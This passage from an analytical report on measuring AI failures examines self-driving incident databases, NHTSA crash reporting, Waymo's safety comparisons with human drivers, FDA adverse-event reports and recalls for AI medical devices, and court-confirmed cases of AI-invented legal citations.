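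The phases are also fragile. The AIID averaged 0.6 self-driving incidents a month over its whole history, so a month with one incident was already above average, and none ever qualified as "rare". Whether a steady month with one incident counted as "endemic and mitigated" or "endemic and unmitigated" depended on the researchers' threshold. They give it as 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, but their published totals match 0.5. Switching between the two would change the phase of 26 months.

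The dates are also inconsistent. January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, not 85. The percentages fit 85, since 13 out of 85 is 15.3% and no whole number out of 74 gives that figure. An 85-month period ending in February 2025 would have started in February 2018. The error may be only in the description, but anyone repeating the analysis would have to guess which months to use.

A larger problem is that the two series cover different things. The AIID's 75 incidents include crashes outside California and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision. One isn't a collision but a 2021 allegation that Tesla misrepresented its software. California's reports include collisions that only scratched a bumper. The AIID could therefore track serious crashes fairly well and still correlate poorly with a series that includes many minor ones. A fairer test would restrict both records to Californian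 crashes that injured somebody.

Despite these reservations, the result is evidence against using monthly AIID totals to track risk. The correlation and the match between turning points are also poor, and neither depends on the phases.

### Reading the entries instead of counting them

Abraham and colleagues argue that an expert who reads the AIID's entries can still recover changes that the statistics miss. To show this, they set aside the Tesla incidents and those outside California and picked out three events. A collision between a Waymo car and a bus in February 2016 marked the arrival of self-driving cars. A Cruise crash in San Francisco in June 2022 marked the entry of a second large fleet, and the pedestrian case of October 2023 marked its exit. The June 2022 crash came six months after a turning point in California's reports, and the October 2023 case came two months after another.

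This is weaker evidence than the statistical tests. The researchers read the entries themselves, already knowing what had happened to Cruise, and no panel read them without that knowledge. A match within six months is also fairly easy to find, because California has five turning points in about five years. A convincing test would ask several experts who had never seen the DMV's data to date the changes from the entries.

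To reach this reading, the researchers also assume that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven, reasoning that no company seeking a profit would make its cars more dangerous. But a software update or a move to a new city could raise the risk per mile, which is what a regulator would most want to know. The researchers accept that their method identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. The AIID can help show when a company started or stopped driving in a place, but calculating the crash rate requires crash reports and the number of miles driven.

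### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began requiring crash reports nationally in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies for three years from its issue that April. The manufacturers, developers and operators named in the order must report crashes, but car owners and independent dealers do not have to.

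The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, steers and controls the speed, but a human must pay attention throughout. A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched itself off just before the impact.

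| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report | Report | Five days after notice |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report | No report | Five days after notice |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
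| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report | None |

The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. Before that, companies had to report any property damage from an automated car's crash. The amendment also ended the requirement that several companies report the same crash, unless they have different information. Both changes reduce the number of reports without making the cars safer, so a fall in reports after June 2025 is not evidence that the cars have improved.

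Under the order, a company must report a crash once it receives notice of it from any source, including a customer's complaint, a news article or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The order therefore produces incident reports rather than confirmed failures. The main difference from a news database is that a company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

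The public sees less of each crash report than the regulator does, because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Researchers need the written account most, since it may be the only part of the report that explains who hit whom and why.

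NHTSA received fourteen comments when it sought to renew the order in 2026. Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reporting "essential" in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, and most of the other commenters also supported the order but asked for changes. NHTSA left it unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency declined to collect reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. It described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects and said it is not currently a programme for comparing crash rates. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

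### Why the counts cannot rank manufacturers

People still use these data to compare manufacturers. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. Other manufacturers rely on owners to tell them about crashes, and owners may not mention that the driver assistance system was on.

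In an invented example, two manufacturers' fleets of Level 2 cars each drive 100 million miles and have 200 crashes that meet the federal reporting criteria. The first manufacturer's cars send it data after a crash, so it learns of 95% of them and files 190 reports. The second learns of 25% from its customers and files 50. Judged by the number of reports, the first manufacturer's cars look almost four times as dangerous, although both fleets crash at the same rate.

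The problem is smaller for driverless taxis, because they carry many sensors and the operator runs the fleet itself. But the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so NHTSA cannot turn its crash counts into rates.

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, analysed the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It deleted hundreds of redundant records and removed cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had taken place, which left 736 crashes. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of these: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Waymo has the most crashes on this list, but it is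 the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so Zoox's crash rate could be lower than Waymo's or much higher.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Most of these miles were in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it files under the federal order. It compares them with human drivers' crashes in the same counties, using police records and mileage estimates.

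How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo has had to report contacts that most people would never mention. In 41% of its reported crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Waymo says that nobody can estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have such bumps, so a comparison that included every contact would have a reliable count only for Waymo.

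Police-reported crashes can be compared with a figure for human drivers. Waymo's researchers made this comparison in an early study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. IIHS used its own estimate of which crashes a person would report. More serious outcomes, such as injuries and deployed airbags, are harder to overlook and matter more.

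| Outcome | Source | Miles (million) | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo lower by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | Kusano and colleagues | 7 | 2.1 | 4 to 5 | About half |
| Crash a person would report | IIHS | 50 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 68% (59–75%) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 271 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 271 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
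| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 271 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human rates as exact, although errors in those rates could matter more than chance. The intervals are based on 64 crashes in the IIHS study and, as estimated from Waymo's published totals, about 183 injury crashes, 80 airbag crashes and 3 serious crashes.

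Waymo's rate is clearly lower than the human rate for every outcome, by between about half and 95%. The 95% figure, for serious crashes, is the least certain because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by publication. Three more confirmed cases would double the count, although the rate would still be about 90% below the human rate.

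Waymo's advantage also varies with the kind of crash. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. Those 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so the totals include both crashes its cars caused and crashes in which someone drove into them.

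A comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates can easily be off by a factor of nearly two if it counts crashed vehicles for robotaxis but crashes for human drivers. In 2022 American drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

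Abraham and colleagues may have made a version of this mistake. They divide 39 AIID incidents by 23.4 million self-driving miles in California, get 1.67 incidents per million miles, and call this comparable with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The second figure seems to count crashes rather than vehicles. They warn that the AIID's incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles are all Californian. The AIID also misses most collisions, so its incident rate cannot be used to judge whether self-driving cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

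### Correcting for the crashes people do not report

Waymo has to report every crash that meets the federal criteria. Human drivers often don't report theirs, because they fear a higher insurance premium or think the damage is too minor to be worth the trouble. The recording probability described in the first section is therefore close to 100% for Waymo and much lower for human drivers. Without a correction, human drivers would look safer than they are.

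NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. With this correction, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Without it, the human rate is about 2.56, and Waymo's is 74% lower. If people failed to report half of their injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 87% lower.

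Waymo uses a single national figure to correct for unreported human crashes in all its cities, though it acknowledges that reporting may differ between them. It gives no margin of error for the correction because the estimate combines several sources. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons have no correction. Some of those crashes presumably go unreported too, which would make the human rates too low and Waymo's advantage slightly larger than the table shows.

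Waymo gives two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that people do not report, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Correcting for unreported crashes would multiply the recorded count of human-driver crashes by 2.5 using the first figure and by 3.3 using the second. The choice of figure alone would therefore change a comparison based on minor damage by almost a third.

IIHS removed from the robotaxi record the crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding missing crashes to the human record. The researchers had to judge which crashes to remove, and assumed, for example, that the police would not have heard about a crash if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Even if they wrongly removed as many of Waymo's driverless crashes as they kept, the correct count would be 128 instead of 64. Human drivers would have about 200 over the same distance, so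 Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide crash data that doesn't depend on the police. A liability claim is a demand for payment from someone who holds the insured driver responsible for damage or injury. Insurers record these claims for both robotaxis and ordinary cars, and an injured person has a financial reason to make one whether or not an officer came to the scene.

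Waymo cites two studies that it carried out with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. However, a true rate of 0.8 injury claims per million miles would still produce none over that distance about one time in twenty. The second study, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, covered 25 million miles. It did find some bodily-injury claims, so the "complete elimination" of these claims did not last, but there were still 92% fewer than for human drivers, and 88% fewer property-damage claims.

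The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven vehicles from the model years 2018 to 2021, which addresses a common complaint that human drivers in these comparisons include many people in old cars without modern safety features. The reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. Newer cars had fewer claims than the general population, but this accounts for little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

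Liability claims, unlike crash counts, depend on who was at fault. If a driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi, the crash appears in the federal data, but the claim will normally go to that driver's insurer. This may be one reason the claims studies show larger reductions than the IIHS study, which counted every police-reportable crash regardless of fault. Claims are better for estimating how much harm Waymo's cars are responsible for, while crash data are better for estimating how likely a passenger is to be in a crash.

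The number of insurance claims also depends on how willing people are to make them. People may be quicker to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse. They may also be less likely to claim if they know that the car filmed the crash. Nobody has a national estimate of these effects like the one for police reports. But the claims and police data both show a large reduction, which is reassuring because errors in the two sources would probably have different causes.

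### Who did the counting, and on which roads

Waymo's employees wrote the main comparisons with human drivers, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo replies that it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download its mileage, its crash list and the human benchmarks. IIHS did its own analysis and found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure of 82%.

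IIHS's method is more independent than its data, because Waymo is the only source for both the crash reports and the mileage. A company that hid a crash would risk a large fine, but no federal rule requires it to publish its mileage, and overstating that mileage would lower every rate in the table. There is no sign that Waymo has overstated its mileage, but a regulator could remove the doubt by requiring companies to report it. The president of IIHS says the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

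The choice of roads also affects the benchmark. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. Within each city, it gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. This is sensible, since busy streets have more crashes, but it makes the benchmark depend on a model. The resulting human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. If the model overestimated the danger of the streets Waymo uses, it would also overestimate Waymo's advantage. However, the overall human rate for injuries is more than five times Waymo's, so the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole advantage.

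Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison would be biased against Waymo if its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do. The cities where Waymo operates also get little snow. The results therefore apply to city streets in mild climates, and are weak evidence about winter motorway driving in a snowy state such as Minnesota.

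IIHS's results by city show why small samples need careful interpretation. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had only just started. Any conclusion about Austin in 2024 would have rested on very few crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin figures measure different outcomes, so they do not contradict each other. Favourable results can also rest on few crashes. Kusano and colleagues reported an 85% reduction in injury crashes after 7.14 million miles, but their rate of 0.41 per million miles corresponds to just three crashes.

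Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt and could account for part of the drop in injury crashes, even though Waymo also counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars. Airbag deployments are a better test because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with a deployed airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

Critics can also question whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Those are fair reasons for using the average, but the comparison doesn't show whether a robotaxi is safer than a careful driver.

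Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but Waymo does not report a separate rate for them because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. For example, if human drivers would average three fatal crashes over some distance, an equally dangerous fleet would have none about 5% of the time, so even a record of no fatal crashes would barely count as evidence that the fleet was safer. Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injuries, but a 95% reduction in that category does not necessarily mean a 95% reduction in deaths.

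Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. The simulation cannot measure how often the software would cause deaths in ways that no human driver would, because it included only crashes that human drivers had.

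## Medical devices: complaints, adverse event reports and recalls

Makers of medical devices must report certain failures to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI. They include heart monitors, navigation systems for surgeons and programs that read scans.

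US law connects all three kinds of record for these devices. A complaint to the manufacturer can lead to an incident report, which the FDA calls a medical device report, and then to a recall, which is a kind of confirmed failure. Events can go unrecorded at every step. Nobody publishes a measure of how much these devices are used that would be equivalent to Waymo's mileage.

### From a complaint to a recall

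In January 2019 a hospital patient tested negative on a HeartFlow Analysis, a software-based test for narrowed heart arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and the patient was urgently sent for cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to the report of this case.

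A problem can be reported only if somebody notices it. Here the chest pain led to a second test, but if the patient had felt well, the wrong result might have gone unnoticed. A hospital must report device-related deaths to both the manufacturer and the FDA, and device-related serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report. A doctor who distrusts a result and simply orders another test may leave no record outside the patient's notes.

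The manufacturer then decides whether it has to report the complaint. The law requires a report if the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The company normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. HeartFlow reported the case as an injury. If it had decided that the complaint did not qualify, the complaint would have stayed in its files. Babic and colleagues say there is very little oversight of reporting. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, in its coverage of a BMJ study. Nearly 30% of the reports in that study were late or lacked dates.

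The report next enters a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that one event can produce four records, if the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and someone reporting voluntarily all submit reports. A single record can also summarise many malfunctions. Until 2019, some companies could file summaries that never appeared in MAUDE. In March 2026, the FDA launched a replacement system, which it said would take over device reports by the end of May. The new system is meant to publish reports in real time, but this won't make the reports more complete.

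Manufacturers usually investigate these events themselves. HeartFlow concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly, but MAUDE still lists the event as an injury. Some investigations fail for lack of information. DarioHealth, which makes a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. A manufacturer's conclusion can also be hard to check. Reuters found 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

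The last step is a recall, which the manufacturer usually starts itself, although the FDA can order one. A recall does not always remove a product from use, since the company may correct it on site or through a software update. A recall confirms that the product had a fault, but not that the fault hurt anyone. Companies can also fix a fault in a routine update without calling it a recall. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Many of those updates probably had nothing to do with safety, but a count of recalls would miss the ones that did.

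### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports about 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943. Two products accounted for 63% of them. A laboratory system that identifies microorganisms had 319 reports, mostly of misidentifications, and Dario's glucose meter had 275. They also state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but this contradicts their own table, in which the four largest product categories together account for only 82%.

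As with chatbots and cars, these totals may reflect wide use or careful reporting rather than danger. Many of the Dario reports describe a user's mistake, such as a test with an expired strip. A hospital monitoring platform called WAVE had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The manufacturers classed 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. Both people who died were Dario users, and neither report linked the death to the device. In one case, the user's husband called to report her death and mentioned her many other health problems. The death category therefore had a precision of zero as a count of deaths caused by AI devices.

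Much of the information that could help an investigator is missing:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts Babic and colleagues give for that item come to 65%, but both figures are well above the one for all devices. The missing information matters more for AI because a program that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients, and the reports do not show where the failures occurred.

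Even the number of reports about AI devices depends on who matches the reports to the devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found 489 adverse events, about half as many as Babic and colleagues did. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may concern a broken cable or a user's mistake, or they may describe an AI error without using any of those words.

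### A surgical device before and after AI

The best-known example in the Reuters investigation is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. In those three years, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From the announcement until November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent says in court filings that it only distributed the system, and Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection.

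The number of TruDi reports a year rose about ninefold, from fewer than three to about 25. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to measure changes in event rates over time. Reporting grew for medical devices in general, from an average of 1.3 million records a year in the FDA's files for 2018 to 2020 to 2.7 million for 2022 to 2025. If TruDi reports had followed that trend, they would have doubled, and surgeons would have had to use the system four or five times as often to account for the rest. That is possible for a product that was new in 2018, especially as the pandemic postponed many operations in 2020, but Reuters gives no figures for its use.

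It is also unclear whether the AI was involved in the reported failures. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports instead allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. The system presumably tracked instruments before 2021 too, so the fault could lie in the older part of the product, in another change made at the same time, or in how the AI and the tracking worked together.

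The increase is still large enough to justify an investigation. Investigators would need the number of operations each year, the software version used in each operation, and the same figures for a similar navigation system without AI. If injuries per operation rose for TruDi after the update but not for the other system, growing use and better reporting would no longer plausibly explain the increase.

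### Why a wrong prediction often produces no report

The reporting rules developed around hardware such as stents and artificial hips. A hip implant that breaks has clearly malfunctioned, but a program that estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease has not necessarily malfunctioned if the patient turns out to be healthy.

Suppose the program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease. If it is accurate, about 20 of them will not have the disease, so about 20 false alarms are expected. If only 30 have the disease, as in an example from Babic and colleagues, the program is badly wrong, but each of the 70 false alarms looks just like one that an accurate program would have produced. A doctor who sees a few of these patients therefore has no malfunction to report. The error can be found only by comparing scores with outcomes for a large group.

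The same applies to a program that becomes less accurate when a hospital uses it on a new group of patients, or that makes more mistakes for one ethnic group than another. Babic and colleagues also describe a hypothetical triage program so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. None of the doctors would think of this as a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA would hear of it.

Clinicians may not know that AI was involved in an adverse event. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of AI outputs, most of them in the background, and that most electronic health records do not mark which decisions AI informed. The FDA's list of MAUDE fields includes none for whether AI contributed to an event. Reporters can choose a code for software problems, but it covers both AI and ordinary programs. *Current challenges and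 the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* therefore had to rely on manual screening to find the relevant reports.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on changes in how their AI devices perform and where hospitals use them. These updates could reveal errors that are invisible in a single patient, if the manufacturer can find out which patients really had the disease. They also want independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would keep cases like the two Dario deaths out of the reports, but it could delay warnings that the FDA now receives within 30 days.

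### Which AI devices companies recall

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. The manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers, although they come from the FDA's database.

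Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) took place within a year of the device's clearance. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which does not require a forward-looking test on patients. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices, though Reuters described it as about twice the "recall rate" of 510(k) devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled, a lower rate than for 510(k) devices without AI.

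The comparison of early recalls may also be unfair to AI devices, because so many of them are new. A device cleared in December 2023 could appear in the study only if its recall came within a year. Lee and colleagues also used a method that allows for this, and estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The risk seems to be highest at the start, but these figures do not show whether it falls faster than for other devices.

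The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly. Another possible explanation is that public companies' devices are more widely used, which the study did not adjust for. Its figures imply that the average recall by a public company covered about seven times as many units as one by a private company, which is consistent with wider use.

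A newer study gives weaker support to the link between clinical testing and fewer recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. The proportion was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but much of this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around those estimates overlap almost completely.

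Recall rates differed more clearly between products with and without hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Some "AI recalls" may therefore concern a sensor or a battery. Alternatively, makers of software-only products may fix more faults through updates that they do not label as recalls.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, only 14 had a report in MAUDE. Another 7 appeared in the European notices but not in MAUDE, and 22 appeared in neither. The researchers searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed reports filed under other names. Even so, companies seem to learn of many faults in other ways, such as their own testing or complaints they didn't have to report.

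### Per output, per decision or per patient

Researchers can sometimes turn reports or recalls into a harm rate by using sales as the measure of exposure. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that doctors inject during cancer treatment, obtained yearly US sales figures from the manufacturer. This works fairly well for a product used once per patient, but a hospital that buys one AI program may use it on a hundred patients or a hundred thousand.

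Santoro discusses three possible denominators for a rate of harm from AI in healthcare. The first is every model output, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is every decision in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. This is the easiest to estimate from existing data, but it counts trivial and decisive uses of AI equally. He argues that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible for the harm.

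The choice can change which of two devices looks safer. In an invented example, Devices A and B are programs that warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Device A recalculates each patient's risk about 100 times during a stay, and Device B does so twice. Each serves 10,000 similar patients, and investigators have found every harm that resulted from a wrong or missing warning.

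| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Outputs | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Harms | 20 | 10 |
| Harms per 100,000 outputs | 2 | 50 |
| Harms per 1,000 AI-assisted decisions | 1 | 2 |
| Harms per 1,000 patients | 2 | 1 |

Device A looks 25 times safer per output and twice as safe per decision, but its patients are twice as likely to be harmed. A hospital choosing between the two should use the rate per patient, because it will treat the same patients whichever device it buys. Device A lowers its rate per output by repeating its calculations, most of which make no difference to anyone's care.

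The rate per decision is useful for judging how often things go wrong when staff respond to a recommendation, but it works less well for missed warnings. If a program gives no warning while a patient develops sepsis, there is no AI-assisted decision to count. Better hospital records would make AI-assisted decisions easier to count, as Santoro suggests, but would not solve this problem.

Rates per patient are hard to compare in practice because hospitals differ. If the hospitals using Device A treated sicker patients, its higher rate might have nothing to do with the software. Hospitals also usually can't tell which harms the software caused, so they would have to count all bad outcomes and compare them with those of similar patients treated without AI. A program could make some fatal mistakes and still reduce total deaths from sepsis.

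## Failures confirmed by courts: invented citations and wrongful arrests

Unlike a recall, a legal record can establish both that a system failed and that the failure harmed someone. Legal records are therefore useful for counting two kinds of failure: court filings that cite cases invented by generative AI, and arrests of innocent people after facial recognition software matched them to a suspect.

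### What the citation database contains

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material that AI had "hallucinated", or made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI remained unconfirmed, which he describes as a judgement call.

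The database held about 160 decisions at the start of July 2025 and 1,455 in mid-May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Each entry is a court decision, which may cover many errors. The entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases, seven misrepresented cases and a false quotation. Some entries involve no punishment because the judge only gave a warning.

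Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database from 12 October 2026. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes, so these figures do not show that people representing themselves are more careless with AI.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British list that includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. It reached 100 entries in October 2026, of which 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors.

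### Few false entries, many missing ones

Charlotin's database should contain few false reports of invented citations, because a judge can look up a citation and ask the party to produce the case. It is less certain that AI was responsible. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 321 list the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". In a 2023 Australian case, the court found that a man had cited fictitious authorities, but said only that he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

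Inferring that AI caused the error is usually reasonable when the cited case does not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson say in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that people invented citations before generative AI, but rarely. The inference is weaker when somebody cites a real case for something it does not support, since lawyers could always make that mistake unaided. Demir reports in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database included this error.

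The database's sensitivity is much harder to establish. An invented citation enters the database only if the filer misses it and an opponent, clerk or judge then checks it. The judge must also mention it in a written decision, and Charlotin must find that decision through tips, targeted searches or automated tools. If the parties settle first or the judge ignores the citation, there is nothing for him to find. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

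Even there, collections of published decisions differ. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, attach warnings to decisions that discuss suspected AI inventions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives these totals for early June 2026:

| Source | Federal decisions | State or territorial decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin (US only) | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
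| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal totals are fairly close, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state decisions as Westlaw. Some of the gap may come from different rules about what deserves a warning. All three include only invented citations that a judge wrote about.

### More use, more checking or worse tools

American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. More lawyers may have used AI, courts may have checked more citations, or the tools may have become less accurate.

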